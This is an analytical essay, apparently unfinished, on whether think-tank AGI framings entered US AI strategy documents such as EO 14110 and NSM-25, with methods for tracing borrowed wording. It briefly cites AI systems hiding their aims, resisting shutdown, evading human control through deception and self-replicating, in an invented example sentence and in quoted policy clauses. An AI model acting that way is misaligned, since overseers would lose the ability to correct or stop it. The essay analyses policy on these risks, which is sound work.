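# Think-tank language about AGI in official US strategy documents, 2021 to 2026

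## The documents, the institutions and how borrowing is tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks, though companies, researchers and institutes define it slightly differently. Since about 2021, a few research institutes in and around Washington have written about AGI for US officials. They have argued, with varying confidence, that it may arrive within years, that the first country to build it may gain a decisive lead, and that it may escape the control of the people who run it. Over the same period, the federal government wrote its own AI strategy in a series of orders, memoranda and plans.

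The two best-known of those documents are the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) and the AI Action Plan that the Trump White House published in July 2025. Neither contains "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", the usual word for AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report with recommendations for US policy, has a chapter on what AGI means and why the choice of definition matters. Yet it names the Action Plan as the immediate institutional context for several of its recommendations.

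Officials may have read about AGI and deliberately left it out of the strategy documents, or they may have adopted the idea under another name. It is also possible that the institutes mattered much less than their output suggests, and that officials got their picture of advanced AI from somewhere else. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what kind of document each one is, who tried to influence it, and what would count as evidence that they succeeded.

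### What each kind of document can do

Presidents direct the executive branch through documents with various names, including executive orders and presidential directives. In January 2000 the counsel to the president asked whether a directive carries less legal weight than an executive order. The Justice Department concluded in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that it does not, because legal effect depends on the substance of the president's act rather than the document's heading. The department cited a 1945 opinion that had treated a letter from President Roosevelt as having the force of law. A directive also stays in force when a new president takes office, unless its own text sets an end or the new president acts against it.

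According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a directive can have the force of law if the president issues it under a legitimate claim of authority and makes it public. The government must print executive orders in the Federal Register, its official gazette, but prints a memorandum there only if the president decides that it has general applicability and legal effect. Presidents keep many national security directives classified for years or decades, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains. Each administration also tends to rename the series, so the same kind of directive is called a "National Security Memorandum" under Biden and a "National Security Presidential Memorandum" under Trump.

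The Biden administration addressed NSM-25 to 26 officials and ordered many of them to complete tasks by set deadlines. For instance, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers "shall prepare" an analysis of the market for AI talent within 180 days. The memorandum's classified annex covers adversaries' use of AI, among other topics. Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum, number 14110, in January 2025, but the memorandum stayed in force for more than sixteen months after that, until he signed its successor, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new text as a replacement that puts speed of adoption ahead of caution.

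The Action Plan, by contrast, is not binding. It consists of short arguments, each followed by "Recommended Policy Actions", and an agency needs legal authority or funding from another source to carry them out. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies run by CSET, one of the institutes described below. Its "enacted" label for the plan is a database category and does not indicate legal force. Reports of advisory commissions are not binding either.

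| Kind of text | Examples and dates | Legal force | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 (August 2018), which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Law; can bind companies as well as agencies | Congress amends or repeals it |
| Executive order | Order 14110 (October 30, 2023); "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (June 2, 2026) | Binds executive agencies, within the president's powers | A president or, where the order rests on a statute, Congress can undo it |
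| National security memorandum | NSM-25 (October 24, 2024); NSPM-11 (June 5, 2026) | Same as an executive order; parts may be secret | As for an executive order |
| Action plan | AI Action Plan (July 23, 2025) | None of its own | The White House drops or replaces it |
| Commission report | Final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (March 2021) | None; advice to Congress and the president | The commission closes |

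The order of June 2, 2026 has drawn less attention than the memorandum issued three days later. DeCesare (2026), in *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons*, treats the two as one programme in which the order provides a framework for assessing the most advanced models and the memorandum provides for faster military adoption.

A commission can easily put a bold sentence about AGI in its report because nobody has to carry it out. A sentence in an order with deadlines has to make sense to the agency lawyers who will decide whether their department has complied. The same framing is therefore more informative in an order than in a commission's foreword, and its absence from an order is less surprising.

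### The institutes

The political scientist Andrew Rich defines a think tank as an independent nonprofit that represents no particular interest and relies on expertise and ideas to influence policy. Lerner (2017) starts from this definition in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a dissertation on how ideas reach Congress. Five think tanks matter most here.

Of the five institutions, RAND has the closest ties to the federal government. It began in 1946 as a research project for the Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It runs federally funded research centres, including ones for the Air Force and the Army. Most of its income is public money, though private philanthropy has paid for some of its recent work on AI.

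The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that has also been the largest private funder of research on AI risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007, is a typical Washington defence think tank. Foundations, arms makers, technology companies and governments fund it, and its two founders, Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both held senior posts in Democratic administrations.

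Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021, when the AI commission he chaired closed. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and SCSP took on some of its staff, so it was in effect a private continuation of an official body. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the newest of the institutions, launched in 2022 with money from philanthropic donors. It works on innovation policy, including immigration, research funding and AI.

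Think tanks differ from AI companies and advocacy groups in presenting themselves mainly as sources of knowledge. AI companies sell the technology under discussion, and rules on testing or exports change their costs. Advocacy groups usually start from the outcome they want, such as a ban or a pause, and look for support. Lerner draws a similar contrast between ordinary interest groups, which seek favours for a particular constituency, and think tanks, which treat information as their capital. Some evidence suggests that the difference shows up in writing. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments that federal agencies had received in 40 proceedings on AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and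 legal sources.

The line is still blurry. Lerner himself describes think tanks as something like an extension of party networks, and argues that the people an institute hires reveal more about it than its claim to independence. Funding blurs the line too. Open Philanthropy has funded at least three of the five (RAND, CSET and IFP), so agreement among those three about AGI does not count as three independent findings. People also move between think tanks and government. Jason Matheny founded CSET, served in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022, and then became president of RAND.

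### Seven framings, and why a word count misses them

A framing here is a claim about what advanced AI is or will be, together with what government should therefore do. Seven framings recur in the think-tank literature on AGI. The example sentences in the table are invented. "Model weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Framing | The claim | Invented example |
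| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | AGI is likely or plausible by a stated or near date | "Machines able to do most office work are likely before 2030, and agencies should budget for them now." |
| Race | The first state to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, so the US must get there first | "Whoever first builds machines that outthink its own scientists will dictate terms to everyone else. It must be us." |
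| Loss of control | Advanced systems may act against human intentions and escape oversight | "A capable enough system could hide its aims and resist shutdown, so no agency should run one without a tested off-switch." |
| Automated research | AI that does AI research could make progress much faster | "Once AI writes its own successors, ten years of progress could fit into one, and annual reviews will come too late." |
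| Theft | Rivals may steal model weights or methods, so laboratories need protection against states | "A spy who copies one file of model weights gets the whole programme free; guard the laboratories accordingly." |
| Preparedness | The date of AGI is uncertain, so government should monitor, test and plan for several outcomes | "Nobody can date the breakthrough, so test every new model and keep plans for a fast and a slow course." |
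| Diffusion | Advantage comes from adopting and exporting AI widely, more than from reaching a threshold first | "The winner will be the country whose hospitals, factories and allies run on its AI, so subsidise adoption." |

None of the seven sentences contains "AGI", which is roughly the problem with counting the word. A drafter can carry over the whole race framing with "machines that outthink its own scientists", and a search for "AGI" will miss it. The same problem arises in the real documents. The Biden administration wrote in 2024 of "increasingly general-purpose" systems, and the Action Plan has a passage on research into "AI control systems". It takes close reading to decide whether either phrase carries a framing from the AGI literature.

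The opposite error is also possible, because a text can use a loaded word without the framing, as when an official mentions AGI only to dismiss it. "Race" is the most misleading of these words. The Action Plan's full title begins with "Winning the Race", but a race can be a contest in diffusion, for customers and allies, or a contest to cross a threshold first, and the two come with different advice. Ordinary talk of American leadership, which appears throughout nearly every federal paper on technology, refers to neither kind of race.

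Scholars of political narrative handle this by asking questions about a text. The scheme in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of the stories people tell about AI, includes questions such as whether a text portrays AI as a solution, a threat or an enabler of progress, who wins and loses in the future it describes, and whether the development of AI looks inevitable or open to human choice. This method catches what a keyword search misses but relies more on the reader's judgment. A reader determined to find AGI in a federal document can probably find it in any sentence about "powerful" AI. The requirement that a text contain both a claim about the technology and a consequence for policy partly guards against that.

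### Four tests of borrowing

If an institute publishes a proposal in March and the White House publishes something similar in October, the similarity alone is weak evidence of borrowing. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match a group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator. They also report that computational studies find at best weak associations between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. Four further questions help assess whether borrowing occurred.

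Shared wording is good evidence of borrowing when hardly anyone else was using the phrase. A shared proposal is also good evidence when its details, such as the agency, deadline or number it specifies, are so specific that two people would be unlikely to come up with it separately.

Establishing which text came first is often difficult. Agencies circulate drafts for months before they publish a strategy, and officials brief outside experts during that time, so an institute's report may echo a draft that the public has not yet seen. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, warn of the same problem in Congress. A bill that later becomes law has usually been public for months, so it may have shaped bills that seem to anticipate it.

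One test is whether a documented channel exists, such as an author who moved into government, a meeting in an official's calendar, a footnote or testimony at a hearing. Sometimes a participant says where the idea came from. Wilkerson and colleagues recall that the individual mandate in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the duty to buy health insurance, had first appeared in Congress in Republican bills of 1993. Every Republican in Congress opposed the 2010 law. Mitt Romney, whose reform in Massachusetts also used the mandate, said that he got the idea from Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Comparing texts could not have established that chain as well.

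However, a citation to a public comment shows that somebody read it, which does not necessarily mean that it changed the policy. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, and Love argues that they did so to build a record that would hold up in court.

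The last test is whether another source explains the match better. The Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool for finding copied bills, found a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill that matches a 2012 Louisiana bill almost perfectly. The differences are mostly misspellings and formatting. The match is too close to be plausibly due to chance, but Wisconsin may have copied Louisiana, or both states may have copied a model bill from an outside group, and we can't tell from the match which happened. AI strategy documents have many other possible sources, including AI companies, academic papers, members of Congress and, most often, the government's own earlier documents, which drafters routinely copy.

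Tran and colleagues cite a finding by Furnas and others that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties draw on largely different science. Only 5 percent of the cited papers were cited by both sides. A framing that appears in both a Biden text and a Trump text is therefore more likely to come from language in general circulation than from a single institute, unless the record shows otherwise.

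### Measuring shared wording

Researchers have learned to answer only one of the four questions by computer, the one about wording. The best worked example is the study of the Affordable Care Act by Wilkerson and colleagues, who wanted to know where the provisions of the 906-page law came from. They defined a policy idea narrowly, as a passage that gives someone legal authority or a legal duty, and compared the law with every version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–10. These 28,891 versions contain 119,704 distinct sections, which form some 7.2 billion possible pairs.

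The first step throws most of these away. The program kept a pair only if its two sections shared at least five sequences of ten words, and it ignored sequences that turned up more than a hundred times. That left about 1.6 million pairs. To these the researchers applied the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find matching stretches of DNA. It performs a "local" alignment: it looks for the best-matching passages inside two texts and pays no attention to how different the rest is. The core of it is one rule,

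H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + W(i, j), E(i, j), F(i, j) }

where H(i, j) is the score of the best alignment that ends at character i of one text and character j of the other. W is +2 if the two characters match and −1 if they don't. E and F are the best scores if one text has extra characters at that point; such a gap costs 5 points, plus half a point for each character in it. The zero lets the program forget a bad stretch and start afresh. An insertion of 20 characters thus costs 15 points, which eight matching characters win back, and this is why the method can follow a provision through light editing.

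Human readers then judged 3,400 of the better alignments. Only about 16 percent contained a shared policy idea, and the largest group was boilerplate, such as clauses that set up commissions or require reports. With a filter for boilerplate and a threshold score of 1,046, the method found 97.3 percent of the real matches (its recall), but only 65 percent of the pairs it flagged were real (its precision). Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the filter had missed, so the researchers trained it on 2,000 more examples before drawing their conclusions. In the end, 312 of the law's 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills (their closing discussion gives 232).

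One match was a clause that requires employers to give nursing mothers break time. Representative Carolyn Maloney, who had sponsored the clause in an earlier bill, confirmed on her website that it had gone into the law. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that their claims of influence in particular cases rest on this kind of contextual evidence, because text reuse "cannot establish causality".

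*Text as Policy*, by Linder et al., extends the method to bills in state legislatures, with three checks against known cases. Lerner used it to compare expert testimony at hearings with the language of the Dodd-Frank financial reform. Of these studies, Lerner's is the closest to the question of how outsiders' words reach official texts. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) replaces the yes-or-no judgment with five classes of similarity, on the view that bills which look quite different can come from one policy idea. The classes were learned partly from 4,721 human-labelled pairs.

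Only some of this carries over to strategy documents. At two points per character, a score of 1,046 takes at least 523 matching characters, or about 85 to 90 words of unbroken matching text. White House drafters rarely copy that much from anyone, but they might take a phrase or a list, or restate one proposal in their own words. A framing is also usually not a grant of authority, so it falls outside what Wilkerson and colleagues set out to measure. There are only a dozen or so official texts, so a person can read them all. The useful lesson from the bill studies is probably that most shared wording is boilerplate that everyone uses.

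"Frontier AI", for example, is weak evidence of borrowing from any particular source. Its 11 characters would be worth 22 points, but the program would not score it because two words is far below the ten-word minimum. By the end of 2023, the British government had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and four American companies had founded a Frontier Model Forum, so an official who wrote "frontier AI" in 2024 could have picked it up from many places. The same is true of "powerful AI", "strategic competitors" and "maintain a lead".

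The absence of the term "AGI" needs equally careful interpretation. An official may expect AGI within five years and still keep the term out of an order, because agencies can't comply with a word that nobody has defined, or because a colleague in another department finds it embarrassing. The public text may also be incomplete, as with NSM-25, which has a classified annex. But if every synonym counts as AGI and every omission as discretion, no document could count as evidence against think-tank influence, and the claim of influence would be empty. A claim that an official privately expected AGI therefore needs separate evidence, such as an interview, a speech or a memoir by someone involved.

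### Four grades

Each supposed borrowing receives one of four grades, based on the answers to the four questions. A grade applies to one framing in one official text, so an institute may well receive different grades in the same document.

- Traced: a record connects the official passage with the outside source. The record may be a footnote, a statement by an official or a drafter who wrote both texts, and the dates have to fit. The nursing-mothers clause would pass.
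- Probable: the wording or the proposal is distinctive, the institute published first, it had some contact with the office that wrote the official text, and no other source explains the match better. But nobody on record connects the two passages.
- Parallel: both texts carry the framing, but in common words, or at a time when several others were making the same claim. The institute may have helped to spread it. The texts can't settle that.
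- Absent: the framing does not appear in the public text under any name.

When the evidence falls between two grades, the lower one applies. Calling a framing "absent" is a weaker claim than calling it "rejected", which requires evidence that officials considered it, such as a draft that contained it or a speech that argues against it.

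## From the 2021 AI commission to the 2023 executive order

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Eric Schmidt, submitted its final report on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). The commissioners were very concerned about China, writing that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021).

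*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's chapter on the technology itself, lists research frontiers for the coming decade. General AI comes last, after teamwork between people and machines, new ways of learning, computing on small devices and commonsense reasoning. Under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", the commissioners observed that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities. They were also wary of prediction, pointing out that few people would have foreseen five years earlier that a program could write text almost indistinguishable from a person's.

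The commissioners called their own time the "age of deployed AI". In that chapter they mostly discuss systems that people could already use, or soon would, for tasks such as translation and disaster response. Competition with China over such systems is a race in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't fit the race framing because there is no threshold to cross first.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the commission's private successor, didn't need the votes of politically appointed commissioners, and its language soon went further. By January 2025 it was advising the incoming president on how to win the "AGI competition with China" in a memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), that proposed programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. In the intervening years, the federal government adopted a different vocabulary.

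### "Frontier AI" and the compute threshold

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for "frontier AI" models, defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks.

The paper has 24 authors. Eight listed an AI company as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. A ninth, at Harvard, worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Markus Anderljung and Tim Fist listed CNAS, the only one of the five Washington institutes described above to appear among the affiliations. Anderljung's main affiliation was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, which three other authors shared. The rest came from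 universities, a law firm and policy institutes such as Brookings. The acknowledgements thank Paul Scharre of CNAS, Helen Toner of CSET, two senior people at Open Philanthropy and a co-founder of Anthropic. So if federal drafters took anything from this paper, they took it from think tanks and AI companies together. The authors add that nobody on the list necessarily endorses every claim.

"Frontier AI" is easier for an official to use than "AGI" because it compares a model with other models and adds a judgment about danger. AGI is defined by comparison with people, and experts disagree about how to make that comparison. "Frontier AI" can still cover the worries common in the AGI literature. Anderljung and colleagues include evading human control among their four examples of dangerous capabilities. They thought it unclear whether models would develop in that direction, but "rash to dismiss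 the possibility".

Their case for early regulation rests on three problems. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, so a developer may not know what a model can do. Users find ways around safeguards. Models also spread through open release, imitation or theft. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them online within a week. If a dangerous model can leak before its release, rules that start at release come too late, and a regulator needs a way to identify the model before it is built.

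Regulators could use computing power, or "compute", to define which models they cover. Developers must plan and pay for it in advance, and they can count it. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a regulator could cover any foundation model whose training takes more than, for example, 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Estimates at the time put that threshold above any model yet trained. The measure is simple and objective, and anyone who can afford that much compute can presumably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so a fixed number of operations produces more capability each year, and dangerous models could eventually fall below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a formula that would lower it over time, but they do not recommend any one definition.

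### The order's definition, clause by clause

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and it appeared in the Federal Register two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its list of definitions contains neither "AGI" nor "frontier AI". The drafters instead chose "dual-use foundation model", borrowing "dual-use" from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that their own definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for regulation. The October 2024 memorandum, which the order commissioned, does define a frontier AI model.

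Four clauses in the order describe the kind of model, which is "trained on broad data", generally uses self-supervision (learning from data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. All but the parameter count follow the definition of a foundation model that Stanford researchers published in 2021. Anderljung and colleagues quote the same definition, so this part of the order isn't evidence that anyone had read their paper.

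The next clause requires that the model perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that it "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. Scharre, who annotated the order for CNAS (2023), explained that companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but that a few hundred dollars of further training can often remove the refusals. A final sentence therefore keeps a model within the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

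Three examples of dangerous tasks follow, and they are very close to the list in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | A non-expert could design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons | Lower barriers for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
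| Cyberattack | Unprecedented offensive capabilities; a footnote mentions "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | Powerful offensive operations through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to the individual | Not in the definition |

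The third row is the most important for AGI. It shows that a presidential order made loss of control, which many people in Washington still regarded as science fiction, part of a legal definition without using the word "AGI". A model that meets the definition triggers reporting duties.

The wording is a near copy, but the computer method that researchers used on the Affordable Care Act would have missed it. The program would have discarded the two clauses before scoring them because they share no ten-word sequence. Even if scored, they would have received about 90 points, and the researchers required 1,046.

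### Reporting, and the licence that never came

Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training activities and the security around them, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the government's standards institute issued guidance on these tests, the companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last item repeats the loss-of-control framing, since a model that copies itself is hard to switch off.

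The order left the final technical threshold to the secretary and set an interim one, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations presumably kept developers from avoiding the rule by switching to another kind of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

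The order has the same two steps as the paper. It defines models by dangerous capability, then uses compute as a stand-in because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Both also use the figure 10^26, although this is a round number just above the largest training runs of the day, and two groups could have arrived at it separately. In section 4.1 the drafters also told the Department of Energy to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities. This is the preparedness framing in bureaucratic language, since the government is to watch for new capabilities without anyone having to predict when they will arrive.

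Licensing would have gone further than reporting, because companies would have needed the government's permission instead of only having to tell it what they were doing. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, had said publicly that "we need a licensing regime". Anderljung and colleagues quote him but were more cautious. They thought that licences might become appropriate for the riskiest models but would be too heavy a burden for the systems of 2023.

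RAND's Jeff Alstott had meanwhile drafted a detailed licensing proposal. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that he emailed it in April to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff members of both parties had seen it, called it "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted discretion because the document wasn't final.

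Critics feared that licensing would protect the biggest companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that it would entrench the few firms able to cope with it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued instead that rules aimed at frontier models burden the companies that build them and spare smaller rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

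The order's reporting rules do not require developers to obtain a licence. The drafters based the rules on the Defense Production Act, an existing law, and a president would probably have needed a new statute to impose a licensing requirement on private developers. The absence of licensing therefore does not show that RAND was defeated inside the White House. Alstott took his proposal to Congress, where Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework. Trump later rescinded the order, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that his own order of June 2026 has some similar tasks and also does not create formal licensing.

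### RAND's part in the drafting

Some of the best evidence comes from RAND's president, Matheny, who said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action due from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports the remark. "Informed" could mean anything from giving a background briefing to drafting the text.

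Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pressed Matheny for details in a September 2024 letter. He cited a December 2023 Politico report that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. He took this as an attempt to play it down, but the two descriptions are compatible, since a recommendation can take the form of draft text.

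Cruz, who opposes the order, presents it as a plan to control speech in the name of safety, with disinformation as the pretext. The order does name disinformation among the harms of AI. But *Frontier AI Regulation* lists four dangers, and persuasive disinformation is the only one that the drafters left out of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which does not fit his theory well.

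He also writes that the order contains "all six" recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. Those recommendations are in Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 19. The letter doesn't match them to clauses in the order. Even if the count is right, it is hard to interpret, because Biden signed the order less than six weeks after the hearing and White House staff must have been drafting it for some time. If Alstott was helping them, he may have recommended to the senators what he knew was already in the draft. The overlap would then confirm that RAND was involved, but not show who had the ideas first.

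The Senate Homeland Security Committee's hearing page, *Advanced Technology* (2023), lists Dewey Murdick, the executive director of CSET, as a witness alongside Alstott. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's public message had been milder in March, when Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, told a Senate committee that the technology was moving faster than government policy and that the expertise to assess it was mostly in private companies. If the White House accepted this view, it had an obvious reason to ask RAND for help.

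### Grants, fellows and the path from CSET to the White House

The dispute over RAND's role is partly about money. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to spend at Matheny's discretion. Cruz rounds the total to $16 million and counts all of it as money for AI risk. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $42 million in 2021, on top of its founding grant, and CNAS several smaller grants, one of them for Scharre's work. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances Open Philanthropy with his wife, was also an early investor in Anthropic. In September 2023 Matheny joined the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

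Hiday replied that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations, and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". A CSET spokesperson said that the centre alone decides what it studies and recommends. The dates partly support RAND, because Alstott was circulating a detailed proposal in the same month as the first grant, so the money can hardly have produced the thinking behind it. More plausibly, Open Philanthropy chose people who already agreed with it. That still gives a donor influence, because the donor decides which views get staff and time.

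Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to work in government. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks including RAND and CSET. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows might draft rules that matter to their funder.

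Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the programme pursues no policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Politico had found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks. It also promised ideological diversity.

In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summarised the Politico article as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" seems too strong for the fellows, since Politico found many of their placements on Horizon's own website. It fits Alstott's request for secrecy better. We also learn little about Executive Order 14110 from the fellows, because most of the named placements were in Congress, which doesn't write executive orders, and none of this reporting puts a fellow among the drafters.

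Former colleagues are a more likely channel. Matheny had left the White House in June 2022, and Alstott had worked there with him. By 2023 both were at RAND, so the White House was taking advice from people who had recently done the same kind of work on its staff.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites freedom-of-information records showing that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

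Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner concedes that ties to CSET don't prove that the institute or its donors dictated anyone's views. The policy it links to Buchanan is the restriction of chip exports to China. The documents show that people who knew one another from CSET were making AI policy in the White House from 2021, but they provide no other evidence about the October 2023 order.

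### Grading the order

The grades below cover the order's definitions, testing provisions and reporting duties, the parts closest to the AGI literature.

| Framing | Where it appears | Proposed source | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparedness | Tests and reports for models above 10^26 operations | RAND | Probable |
| Theft | Reports on how companies protect model weights | RAND | Probable |
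| Loss of control | The clause on evading human control; tests for self-replication | CNAS, through *Frontier AI Regulation* | Parallel |
| Arrival, race, automated research, diffusion | Nowhere in these parts | None | Absent |

RAND's two grades are based more on evidence of contact than on similar wording. Before July 2023, Matheny had asked for rules on models "above a certain size with a certain level of capability", with guarantees of security, and section 4.2 of the executive order contains weaker versions of the same elements. RAND acknowledges that it made recommendations for some provisions. A grade of "traced" would require a record linking RAND to these particular sentences, and the claim about section 4 comes from a press report cited in Cruz's letter.

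The grade of "parallel" is harsh, since this is the closest match of wording in the order. The paper came out three months before the order and the phrase is unusual, so coincidence seems unlikely. But there is no record of contact between the paper's CNAS authors and the drafters, and a third of the paper's authors worked for AI companies, which could just as easily have introduced the phrase to government. The phrase might even have come from RAND, because Alstott's unpublished proposal was circulating in Washington in April, before either text appeared. Anyone with a copy could check whether it contains the clause.

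## The October 2024 national security memorandum

Executive Order 14110 also commissioned a strategy on AI and national security, and Biden signed the result, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. Its first section describes where AI is going without using the words "AGI" or "superintelligence", and most of the rest assigns tasks to agencies.

The drafters had at least one model that did not come from a think tank. Officials rarely say what they were imitating, but they told Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that early government strategy papers on technologies such as nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS is a large Washington institute outside the five institutes described earlier. Allen and Goldston's paper, *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, gives the example of NSC-68,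 the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union. It calls the analogy imperfect because NSM-25 does not advocate a build-up.

### A trend with no end point

In section 1(d), the Biden administration describes "a paradigm shift within the AI field", most visible in large language models but extending to "increasingly general-purpose" systems. Ben Buchanan, a former CSET researcher who was then the White House special adviser on AI, explained the phrase at a CSIS event in December 2024. According to CSIS's transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024), he said that Defense Department staff tended to answer questions about AI by saying, correctly, that they had been doing it for decades. They meant supervised learning, in which a system learns one task from examples that people have labelled. The memorandum was meant to convey to them that this work was good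 but no longer enough.

Section 1(e) is the closest the public text comes to a forecast. It says that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the "foundational drivers" of recent progress "show little sign of abating". It lists four drivers: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training datasets. It then says that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

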